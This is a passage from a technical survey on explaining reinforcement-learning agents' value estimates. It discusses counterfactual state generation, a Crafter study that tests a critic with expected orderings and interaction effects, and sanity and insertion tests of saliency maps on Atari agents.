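| Validity | The output reaches the target | The target may be a whole plan, not just one action |
| Proximity | The new state resembles the old one | States that look alike can be many moves apart |
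| Sparsity | Few features change | Some changes, such as a new goal, may cost more than others |
| Actionability | Fixed features stay fixed | The environment's rules also fix some features |
| Closeness to the data | The state is realistic | No training set defines what is realistic |
| Causality | Changes respect cause and effect | The environment's own actions can ensure this |
| Recourse | A series of steps leads to the new state | Each step must be a legal action |

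In a follow-up, *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) search only states that the agent could reach by acting. They prefer states that are a few actions away, lie on a path the agent would probably take, and still produce the desired action when chance events intervene. In a small grid game with a dragon to shoot, all the resulting states were realistic and produced the desired action. Of the states from Huber and colleagues' generator, 76% were realistic and 58% produced the action. But the *RACCER* search found a state for only 75% of requests, mainly because a well-trained agent would never take some of the requested actions.

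*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports a similar result in a simulated bike-sharing system. Of the generated states, 82% obeyed basic rules such as station capacity, compared with 100% of the states that searches reached by taking actions. Once trained, the generator took less than a millisecond per state, while the searches took between 35 seconds and three minutes.

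Some of these criteria don't suit the explanation of a critic. Actionability and recourse make sense for someone who wants advice, such as a rejected loan applicant. An agent can't move the exit of a maze, but moving it is a good way to find out whether the critic's estimate depends on its location.

Restricting a counterfactual search to realistic states can hide which feature drives the value estimate. In CoinRun, such a search would have to remove the coin and the long wall together, whichever one the estimate depends on. The smallest realistic change may therefore include features that only correlate with the one responsible.

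### When the generator is at fault

Without a requirement of realism, though, a search may exploit the network's errors. A faint pattern of pixels that causes an error in the critic's estimate can be a smaller change than removing an enemy, so minimising the distance favours it. When Rupprecht and colleagues optimised pixels directly, the images met the objective but looked nothing like the game. A generator makes this less likely, but it can add artefacts. Olson and colleagues show a Seaquest frame with two submarines, although the game only ever has one, and report that small objects such as shots sometimes vanish. If a shot disappears by accident, a viewer may wrongly conclude that it mattered to the critic's estimate.

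The simplest way to catch these problems is to adapt Huber and colleagues' test by running the critic on the generated state and comparing its estimate with the target. Another check is to have the generator rebuild the original frame with no change requested, then run the critic on the result. If the original estimate is 0.70, the rebuilt frame's is 0.62 and the counterfactual's is 0.40, then 0.08 of the 0.30 fall came from the rebuilding. Rupprecht and colleagues ran a similar check by making agents play entirely from rebuilt frames. In Pong, the average score stayed at 14, compared with −8 for a standard generator. In Q*bert, it fell from 64 to 31, so their generated states for that game deserve less trust.

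If a simulator can load the generated state, one can also run the agent from it and compare the returns with the critic's estimate. A large gap in a realistic state shows that the estimate is wrong, which is useful to know and does not make the explanation faulty.

Undoing the changes one at a time can show which of them matter. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method for classifiers that restores altered features to their original values, starting with those that changed least. In CoinRun, putting the wall back without the coin would show which of the two drives the critic's estimate and which only correlates with it, but the frame would be unrealistic. When states consist of symbols instead of pixels, as in Naderi and colleagues' study of Crafter, a researcher can make such edits by hand and so avoid the artefacts a generator can add.

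## Editing one element of a state: the Crafter study

When a game stores each state as a list of symbols, a researcher can delete one element, such as a diamond on the map or a pickaxe in the agent's inventory, leave the rest unchanged, and run the critic again. Naderi and colleagues argue that such edits separate causes from correlations, because only the edited element can account for a change in the estimate.

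This is a strong argument, which regressions and probes on unedited states can't provide. In October 2026, Naderi and colleagues applied the method to a critic trained in Crafter and concluded that it had learned several of the game's rules. Their edits show convincingly that the critic's estimates depend on certain objects, but the evidence that it learned rules is weaker for some objects than for others.

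### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game in which every episode takes place on a new map. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each one in an episode. The agent has at most nine health points, and it loses 0.1 reward for each point lost and gains 0.1 for each point recovered. Food, water and energy run down over time, and health drains once any of them is empty.

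Many achievements depend on earlier ones. Mining diamonds, for instance, requires an iron pickaxe, which the agent has to make from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. The game is hard for people too. In 100 games that Hafner recorded, experts collected a diamond in 12% and ate a ripe plant in 8%.

Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues describe in *Craftax* (2024). Its symbolic observation is a list of 1,345 numbers. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), 1,323 of these describe the 63 visible squares and 12 describe the inventory. Four more give the levels of health, food, water and energy, and the rest cover the agent's direction, the light, and whether the agent is asleep. The list doesn't record which achievements the agent has completed,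 and this agent has no memory of earlier steps.

The team trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method. Training ran for 100 billion steps, but the experiments use a copy saved at 10 billion. That copy played 10,000 new episodes, about 9.4 million steps in all, and collected a diamond in 35.0% of them. All the results come from a single training run, so the paper's confidence intervals reflect variation between game states but not between trained networks. A second agent might have learned something different.

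### Testing a critic with expected orderings

The study's main tool is the expected ordering, a prediction about how a critic should rank several versions of the same state:

1. Select states with some property, such as a diamond directly in front of the agent.
2. Edit each state to produce several versions, for example with and without the diamond.
3. Use the rules of the game to predict which version should have the highest value.
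4. Run the critic on every version and count the states where its ranking matches the prediction.

The share of matching states is the success rate. The critic's weights stay fixed throughout.

Earlier papers ran similar tests. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, had experts write rules for an agent that plays a strategy game, then searched for violations. The rules could include orderings of the agent's value estimates. One rule flagged states where the agent estimated some chance of winning after it had already lost. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions.

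Both of those projects looked for mistakes, which is easier than proving that a network has learned something. Software testers call a required relation between outputs, such as an expected ordering, a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents, warns that satisfying these relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. If the expected ordering is right, a critic that violates it has made an error, but one that satisfies it may still not have learned what the test was meant to check.

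### How often the critic matched the predictions

| Expected result | States tested | Success rate | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late inventory lowers the estimate in both an early and a late scene | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25–50% |
| Diamond with iron pickaxe ranks highest of four versions | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe ranks highest of four versions | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
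| Ripe plant ranks above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water adds most when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 25% or less |
| A cow adds most when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 25% or less |

The last column gives the success rate of a critic that ranks the versions at random, which is 50% for a pair and 25% for picking the best of four. The inventory test requires two correct comparisons, which would happen 25% of the time if the comparisons were independent and each had a 50% chance of being correct. If swapping the inventory always had the same effect in both scenes, the two comparisons would succeed or fail together, and the rate would be 50%. For water and cows, the predicted difference must be both positive and the largest of four, so the chance rate is slightly below 25%.

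All six results are far above chance. Naderi and colleagues also ran the diamond, iron and plant tests on copies of the network saved during training. Success rates were noisy before the agent had ever completed the relevant achievement, and rose as the agent learned to complete it.

In an example episode, the critic's estimates began high, fell quickly as the agent completed achievements, and stayed near zero from about step 300 until the agent found a diamond at step 610. This decline makes sense because each achievement gives a reward only once, but the critic's input doesn't show which achievements are complete. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the inventory to estimate this instead. To test this, they took one observation from 20% of the way through each episode and another from 80%, and swapped the 12 inventory numbers between them. The late inventory lowered the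 estimate in both scenes for 8,906 of the 10,000 pairs. In another 100 pairs the two inventories were identical, so swapping them could not change the estimates.

Changing the inventory therefore changes the estimate, although in the game the inventory only correlates with the list of completed achievements, which is what limits future reward. In one example, the team added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe to an empty inventory one at a time, and the estimate generally fell. An agent that was given those tools could still earn the rewards for making them, but the critic would lower its estimate as though those rewards were no longer available. Matthews and colleagues expose the game's entire state as a single object, so researchers could in principle load a state with the added tools and measure the returns that follow.

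The swap changed all 12 numbers at once, so it doesn't show which items matter or whether each one lowers the estimate. This limitation is important for interpreting the diamond test.

### Adding bonuses or learning a rule

For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each state by keeping or removing the diamond and keeping or removing the iron pickaxe. They predicted that the critic would rank the version with both highest if it had learned the rule. They conclude from the 95.61% success rate that the critic learned when a diamond is collectable and did not merely associate diamonds with reward.

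The test can't support that conclusion by itself. A critic that added 0.5 to its estimate for a visible diamond and 0.3 for an iron pickaxe, without connecting the two, would rank the version with both highest in every state. It would score 100%, better than the real critic, even though it had learned two separate correlations and no rule. Random ordering is therefore the wrong comparison for a claim about rules.

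A different calculation with the same four estimates separates the two cases:

$$I = V(\text{both}) - V(\text{diamond only}) - V(\text{pickaxe only}) + V(\text{neither})$$

This is the interaction between diamond and pickaxe. It measures how much more the pickaxe adds to the estimate when a diamond is present than when one is absent. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, show that a difference of this form is zero exactly when the two features only add their separate effects. Four invented critics show how the interaction and the ordering test can disagree, with all estimates measured relative to the version with neither object:

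| Critic | Diamond only | Pickaxe only | Both | Passes the ordering test | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two bonuses | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes | 0 |
| Adds a diamond bonus, subtracts for the pickaxe | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| Values the diamond only with the pickaxe | 0 | −0.2 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Values the diamond alone, but more with the pickaxe | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.4 |

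The second row shows why the inventory effect matters. If an iron pickaxe lowers the estimate when no diamond is present, as the inventory results suggest, then a critic that only adds separate effects would rank the diamond without the pickaxe highest and fail the test. To see this in general, rewrite the interaction as

$$I = \big[V(\text{both}) - V(\text{diamond only})\big] - \big[V(\text{pickaxe only}) - V(\text{neither})\big]$$

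Passing the ordering test makes the first bracket positive. If the pickaxe alone lowers the estimate, the second bracket is negative, so the interaction must be positive. Naderi and colleagues make a similar point informally when they predict that the diamond with the pickaxe will outweigh the disadvantage of having an extra item.

This makes it likely, but not certain, that the real critic has a positive interaction in many of the 3,483 states. The inventory swap moved every item together, at fixed points in the episode, and one iron pickaxe next to a diamond may have a different effect. A pickaxe could also raise the estimate without a visible diamond, because the agent might find one later. The paper doesn't report the interaction for diamonds or for iron, although the team had already computed all four estimates for every state and could have found it by subtraction.

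Even a positive interaction wouldn't prove that the critic values diamonds only when the agent has the pickaxe. The critic in the last row of the table has an interaction of 0.4 but still raises its estimate by 0.5 for a diamond the agent can't mine. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) explains that "and" rules and "or" rules both reduce to an exclusive-or pattern plus separate effects of each feature, so the interaction has to be read together with those effects. The relevant effect here is V(diamond only) − V(neither), which the success rate doesn't measure. If the critic has learned the rule, this difference should be small, but it may not be zero, because an agent that sees a diamond can sometimes make a pickaxe and come back.

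The plant result has a similar limitation. Changing a ripe plant to an unripe one lowered the estimate by 0.652 on average, a large effect given that eating the plant earns a reward of 1. But the observation encodes ripe and unripe plants as different kinds of square, so a critic could produce this drop by adding a bonus for every ripe plant in view, whether or not the agent could reach it.

The water and food tests are better designed, because they compare differences between estimates. For each state, the team set health to 2 or 9 and the water level to 0 or 9, and measured how much visible water added to the estimate in each case:

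$$\Delta(h, r) = V(\text{health } h, \text{ level } r, \text{ water visible}) - V(\text{health } h, \text{ level } r, \text{ no water visible})$$

Δ(2, 0) should be positive and larger than the other three differences. A critic that simply added a bonus for water would fail because it would give the same Δ in all four cases. Comparing Δ(2, 0) with Δ(2, 9) tests for an interaction between visible water and thirst. The critic passed this test in 98.47% of states, and the corresponding test for cows and hunger in 99.82%.

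This is the study's best evidence that the critic combines two parts of the state as the game requires. The effect of health is less consistent. In 85.63% of states, water added more to the value estimate at low health than at full health, with the water level at zero in both cases. The figure for cows was 83.53%. These comparisons account for most of the failures in the combined tests.

### From value estimates to a world model

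Naderi and colleagues go further and say the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning it has learned how the environment works as a by-product of predicting reward. A modest version of this claim is reasonable for the water and food results, since the critic's estimates reflect how thirst and hunger change the usefulness of water and cows.

A model in the stronger sense would predict which state follows each action, and value estimates may not determine this. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal, where the value of a square under the best policy depends only on its distance from the goal. If two squares are equally far away, the action values can't show which of them an action leads to, so different worlds can produce identical values.

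They also prove that action values can determine the world's dynamics when an agent has learned them for enough different goals. In a finite world with chance events, their guarantee requires goals that span the whole set of states. The Crafter agent learned from one fixed reward function in a world where creatures move at random, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The orderings show that the critic has learned something about which situations lead to reward, but not that anyone could use the critic to predict what will happen next.

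### How the choice of states and edits affects the results

The diamond states all come from the moment just before the agent first collected a diamond, when it was awake, facing the diamond and carrying an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore covers only diamonds within immediate reach and doesn't show whether the critic can judge a distant one.

This choice also means that the version that should rank highest is always the original state, and the other three are always edited. A critic whose estimates fell after any unfamiliar change would pass for the wrong reason. The iron and plant tests share this problem. A good check would be to add a pickaxe to states that have a diamond but no pickaxe, and see whether the estimate rises. The inventory test already works in both directions, because the estimate must rise when a late scene is given an early inventory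 and fall when an early scene is given a late one.

The team also had to exclude states in which the agent held the materials to make another pickaxe, because the critic might reasonably predict reward from making one even after the agent lost the first. This removed 21 of 3,504 diamond states but a third of the iron states (3,281 of 9,848). The two success rates therefore come from quite different selections of states, so the lower rate for iron is not good evidence that the critic learned the iron rule less well.

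Removing an object also means putting something in its place, so the team replaced every visible diamond or iron square with stone. Stone still blocks the way, but the agent can mine it. The team accepts that stone isn't a neutral replacement. If stone lowered the estimate, the versions without a diamond would rank lower for a reason unrelated to diamonds.

The interaction is less vulnerable to this. If stone changes the estimate by the same amount c with and without the iron pickaxe, V(pickaxe only) and V(neither) both change by c. The changes cancel because the interaction subtracts the first term and adds the second. The assumption is plausible because the agent can mine stone with a basic wood pickaxe, which the edit leaves in the inventory.

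The ordering test does not work for common resources. Naderi and colleagues found that the critic typically ranks stone with a wood pickaxe below stone without one, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. The pickaxe lowers the estimate through the inventory effect, and stone is too common to make up for it. The agent collected stone in every episode logged at this stage of training, so the failed ordering is weak evidence about whether the critic learned that stone requires the pickaxe. The interaction would remove a constant inventory effect, but it might also be close to zero, since one visible patch of stone hardly matters when there is more just out of view.

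### Episodes that ended in lava

Of the 10,000 evaluation episodes, 69.0% ended when the agent walked into lava. The share was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the others. Hafner's design has no separate penalty for dying, because losing health already reduces the reward. But in Naderi and colleagues' version, walking into lava ends the episode without any negative reward, while starvation and combat reduce the reward by 0.1 for each health point lost.

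Their explanation is that continuing to play can be worth less than stopping. Once the agent has completed nearly everything, most of the remaining rewards come from losing and regaining health. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01, whereas ending the episode is worth zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a more extreme version of this. If all rewards are negative, an idealised agent that knows its environment will choose an action that ends its existence whenever one is available.

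The states just before lava entry fit this account. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of them, so the agent was probably close to losing health, although health was still full in 57.2%. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of these states.

That last figure is hard to interpret. If the agent is certain to step into lava without a penalty, the correct value is zero. A negative estimate must therefore be an error or reflect some chance that the agent will do something else. The paper doesn't report how far below zero the estimates were, so some may be small errors around zero. It also doesn't report how often estimates were negative in similar states where the agent stayed away from lava.

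The team then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying from any cause. This agent stopped ending its episodes in lava and became significantly better at collecting diamonds and eating plants, the two achievements the first agent found hardest. This is good evidence that the missing penalty caused the behaviour. The size of the improvement is less certain, because each agent comes from a single run and the training schedules differed. The second agent's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell to its final level over 10 billion steps, while the first agent's was set to fall over 100 billion and was still near the start of that decline.

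Naderi and colleagues could also have applied their method to the first agent. Refilling its food, water and energy in the states just before it entered the lava would show whether low supplies pushed the estimates below zero.

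## Do saliency maps reflect what the network learned?

Naderi and colleagues tested their hypotheses about the Crafter critic by editing the game and running the critic again. Researchers who interpret saliency maps have usually skipped this step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) conclude that the maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't establish them.

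Sceptics argue that saliency maps measure only sensitivity to altered pixels, but people use them to infer, for example, that the agent has learned to aim at a tunnel or to anticipate a reward. Altering pixels doesn't test those claims. A more basic worry is that a map can't show what the network learned if it stays nearly the same after random numbers replace the learned weights.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

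Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Every claim was based on reading the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also included a proposed explanation. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, Rupprecht and colleagues confirmed that their Seaquest agent died mainly from suffocation. For another, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it.

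The untested claims include Wang and colleagues' account of the value stream and the road in Enduro, and Greydanus and colleagues' suggestion that the Space Invaders critic highlights a target because it predicts a reward.

Atrey and colleagues argue that some of the claims can't be refuted, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy. They say it is unclear what would count against "misunderstanding". This seems too strong, because the claim is vague but could be made testable. If the agent mistakes divers for enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should barely change its outputs, and a large change would be evidence against the claim.

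They propose a template for this: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a representation that results in a certain behaviour. An example for Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to send the ball there.

### Moving the tunnel

To test such hypotheses, the team used Toybox, which has versions of several Atari games that let researchers set the score and the positions of objects. The game then draws the altered frame itself, without blurs or patches. The team trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar and made saliency maps using gradients, blurring, and hiding one object at a time.

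If the Breakout agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region of the saliency map should have followed the tunnel when all the bricks shifted sideways. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern.

This is good evidence against the general claim about tunnels, but not against the accuracy of the maps. A network trained mostly on tunnels in one place may respond strongly to those and weakly to others, in which case the map of every frame could be correct. The experiment also measured only saliency, so it doesn't show whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnel.

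In Amidar, the agent must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the agent's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's play by different amounts, but the score's brightness on the maps varied over time almost as it did in normal games. For blur maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between −0.10 and −0.02.

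Brightness on the saliency maps was therefore a poor guide to how much a change would hurt the agent's play. But the maps correctly highlighted the score as relevant, since changing it did affect how the agent played.

The last hypothesis was that the agent avoids collisions by identifying enemies close to it, so nearer enemies should be brighter. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and brightness in the blur maps were weakly correlated, at −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, four of the five correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero and the fifth was −0.13, so distance apparently had little effect on brightness.

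All these agents had critics, but the experiments report rewards and saliency, not how the value estimates changed. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André also object that when a hypothesis fails, it is unclear whether the map was wrong or the observer misread it. They ran two automatic tests that don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

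### Replacing learned weights with random ones

The first test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which checked whether image classifiers' saliency maps change when the weights do. For f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. A method that only traced the outlines of objects would produce the same map for any weights.

Huber, Limmer and André compared five methods:

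- Occlusion covers a small square with a plain colour and records how far the value of the chosen action falls.
- The method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes in all the outputs.
- RISE hides random parts of the frame many times and credits each pixel with the average output when it is visible.
- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear regression that gives each patch a weight.
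- SARFA, which Puri, Verma and colleagues introduced in *Explain Your Move* (2019), measures the effect of an alteration on the preference for one action over the others.

They applied these to four deep Q-networks, which played Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 states from each game. For each state, they randomised the network's layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input. After randomising each layer, they made a new map and measured how similar it was to the original.

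Most of the methods passed, but the Greydanus maps barely changed when random weights replaced those in the output layer. This is a serious failure, because that layer turns the network's features into action values. Huber, Limmer and André think this happens because the formula counts every action, so it measures general disturbance in the outputs rather than a change in any particular one.

For example, a hypothetical network's last hidden layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, which are also the values of its two actions. Blurring region A changes (h₁, h₂) by (1, 0), and blurring region B changes it by (0, 0.5). New output weights then make the first action's value 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and the second's −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂.

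| Score | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| All actions, original weights | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| All actions, new weights | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| First action only, original weights | 1 | 0 |
| First action only, new weights | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The score for all actions doesn't change, although the new weights completely change what each action's value depends on. Random weights wouldn't usually preserve the scores exactly, but with many actions, the total squared change depends mainly on how far the hidden layer moved, whatever the weights are.

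Huber, Limmer and André confirmed the diagnosis by testing two variants. Using black circles instead of blur made little difference, while scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the learned weights. The critic's version of the Greydanus score uses a single output, so it shouldn't have this problem, but they couldn't check this because they studied deep Q-networks, which have no separate critic.

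The randomization check also has weaknesses. LIME did badly on the one of three similarity measures that compares edges, probably because LIME's patches have the same boundaries whatever the weights are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results also depend on the data. Both gradient methods it compared passed on tasks designed so that different networks had to use different objects in the same image. Passing is also only weak evidence that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

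### Uncovering the brightest pixels first

The second test, the insertion test, checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest have the most effect on the output:

1. Hide the whole frame.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels with the highest saliency, about 1.2% of the frame.
3. Run the network and record the output.
4. Repeat until the whole frame is visible.
5. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve.

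A good map should uncover the important pixels early, so the output should rise quickly and the area be large. Huber, Limmer and André measured two outputs. The first is the value of the action that the map explains, divided by its value for the complete frame. This stands in for the state value, which is reasonable for an agent that always takes its best action. The second is the action's advantage, which is its value minus the average of all the action values.

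The best method depended on which output they measured. When black pixels hid the frame, the average scores were as follows:

| Game | Value: occlusion | Value: SARFA | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

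In every game, occlusion did better than SARFA on value but worse on advantage. Other methods sometimes did better than both. In Breakout, for example, a version of LIME scored 7.48 on value.

The value scores are oddly high. Every value curve ends at 1, when the whole frame is visible, so an average of 3.08 implies that the network's value estimates were often much higher for partly hidden frames than for the full frame. A perfect explanation would quickly restore the original estimate, but a map scores even better on this test if it makes the estimate overshoot.

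### Why SARFA misses the score display

The split between value and advantage follows from SARFA's design. Puri and colleagues wanted to explain individual moves and objected that earlier maps highlighted anything that changed the evaluation of the whole position. In one of their chess examples, removing White's queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so they argue that the queen shouldn't count as a reason for the move the engine chose.

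SARFA first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{q(s,b)}}$$

It then combines two quantities. Δp is how much the chosen action's share falls when something alters the state. K is 1 if the relative shares of the other actions stay the same, and approaches 0 as they change more. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

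Suppose three actions have values of 5, 3 and 1, and hiding an object lowers them to 3, 1 and −1. The value of the state falls from 5 to 3, but the best action's softmax share stays at 0.87, so Δp and the saliency are both zero.

Leaving such objects out helps people understand a move. Puri and colleagues gave puzzles to 40 chess players, who solved 57% of them without a map, 72% with SARFA maps and 41% with Greydanus maps. But the same omission makes SARFA unsuitable for explaining a value estimate.

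The in-game score is the clearest example. Huber, Limmer and André found that none of the SARFA maps they inspected marked it, while the other four methods regularly did. The researchers point out that the score is a good indicator of a state's value. It may be little help in choosing an action, so someone who relied on SARFA could miss one of the main influences on the value estimate without seeing anything wrong with the map.

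Whether the score also affects play seems to depend on the game. The score affected play in Amidar, but Beylier and colleagues found that recolouring the score display and the wall in Breakout had no measurable effect on any of their agents' rewards. This result doesn't show whether the recolouring changed the agents' value estimates.

### What replaces the hidden pixels

The insertion test has to put something in place of the hidden pixels. Huber, Limmer and André used either black, which is close to the background colour in most Atari games, or random noise. The choice often reversed the results for Pac-Man:

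| Map | Value, black | Value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

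A map made with black squares does very well when the test uses black, but when the test uses noise, it does worse than a map of random numbers. Maps made with grey squares show the opposite pattern, probably because noise between black and white averages to grey. In the main comparison, which didn't include grey squares or blurred SARFA, random maps had the highest advantage scores under noise in both Frostbite and Space Invaders. Their lead was 0.02 in each game, well within sampling error, so it is fairer to say the best methods did no better than chance.

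The comparison also somewhat favours the methods, because the researchers tuned each method's settings to do well on the insertion test. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings, and still no method did well under both kinds of masking and for both outputs.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem arises even for linear functions. Suppose an output is 3x₁ + x₂, with pixels x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the second matters more. Adding 0.5, the average of noise between 0 and 1, raises the output by 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first matters more. Both rankings are correct, and a test that alters pixels in one way will favour maps that measure the effect of that same alteration.

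They also tested image classifiers with 11 ways of filling in pixels. In the insertion test, 80% of the score came from images that were very unlike the training data. None of the existing fill methods both removed the information in a region and kept the image realistic. The tests used classifiers rather than agents, but the same concern applies to game frames that are almost entirely black or noise.

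### Whether the maps or the tests are at fault

Huber, Limmer and André suggest that the dependence on masking may be a flaw in current saliency methods, but also call for more general tests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests of fidelity by three choices: which inputs to compare, how to assess the explanation on each comparison, and how to combine the assessments. Two tests that compare different altered inputs can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

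On this view, most of the masking results are consistent with both the maps being correct and the network depending on the bright regions. An occlusion map made with black squares correctly shows how the output responds to black squares, but it is a mistake to call that response "importance" without saying how the image was altered. In Breakout, a missing brick leaves a black gap, so covering bricks with black shows roughly what happens when they disappear. Covering a finished tunnel with black changes almost nothing, so the tunnel would look unimportant.

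The Greydanus actor score, by contrast, produces a faulty map. A map of an agent's choices should change when random weights replace the layer that computes them, whichever mask is used, but this one does not change as it should. Scoring one action at a time largely fixes the problem.

When testing a critic, it makes sense to choose an alteration that fits the question. To test whether an estimate depends on the score display, one could use Toybox to change the displayed score and record the new estimate. If the maps highlight the display but the estimate hardly changes for any realistic score, the network is sensitive to damage to the display rather than to the number it shows.

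### Newer tests of agents

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly measure fidelity by removing the features an explanation marks as critical and checking how much the agent's performance drops. This tests the actor, and the other recent tests also focus on actions.

Zuo and colleagues hide everything outside a map's bright regions and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. In Seaquest, it did so in 99.6% of frames with their own method, VisionMask, and in about 45% with the Greydanus and SARFA maps. However, VisionMask trains its maps to preserve the agent's action, so this test measures something close to its training objective. The colour used to replace hidden pixels mattered here too. In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5 with the background colour and 51.7 with black, but black gave the better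 result on the opposite test, which removes the map's brightest pixels first.

Beylier and colleagues come closest to meeting Atrey and colleagues' demands. They use each object's total saliency to predict the agent's behaviour, and then test the prediction. In a version of Pong with two balls, they ran 100 trials in which trained agents could reach only one ball. The agents mostly chose the ball with the higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Some agents also kept chasing a second ball that earned no reward, as seemed possible from the maps. The main patterns held with three other saliency methods. This is good evidence that saliency can predict behaviour, but we can learn little from it about value estimates, because these maps don't separate the critic from the actor.

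In another kind of test, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) has a language model read an explanation of a Crafter agent and then predict the agent's decision in a state the model hasn't seen. The explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions. The benchmark treats edits to the state as inherently faithful, because the agent's own decisions confirm them, and Shapley-based attributions as useful but possibly noisy. Since it scores only decisions, an explanation could get full marks even if it left out everything that raises or lowers all the action values equally.

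## Which of two correlated features gets the credit?

In one frame of the CoinRun attribution study, the feature that detects buzzsaws received positive credit at one position and negative credit right next to it. Buzzsaws only harm the agent, so the positive credit looks like a mistake. The researchers suspected that a correlation caused it, either between neighbouring pixels or between objects such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level.

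In their toy example, the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. A critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In the second case, the wall would lower the estimate even though it appears only when success is near.

### Two critics that agree in every training state

Ordinary CoinRun levels can't show which of these critics a network has learned, because the game, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, always puts the coin at the end. Suppose the coin and the wall appear together in 20% of states and are both absent from the rest. The critics then add these amounts to the estimate:

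| State | Share of training states | 1 + 1 critic | 3 − 1 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Coin only | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| Wall only | 0% | 1 | −1 |

The critics differ only in states that never occur in training, so their training losses are identical.

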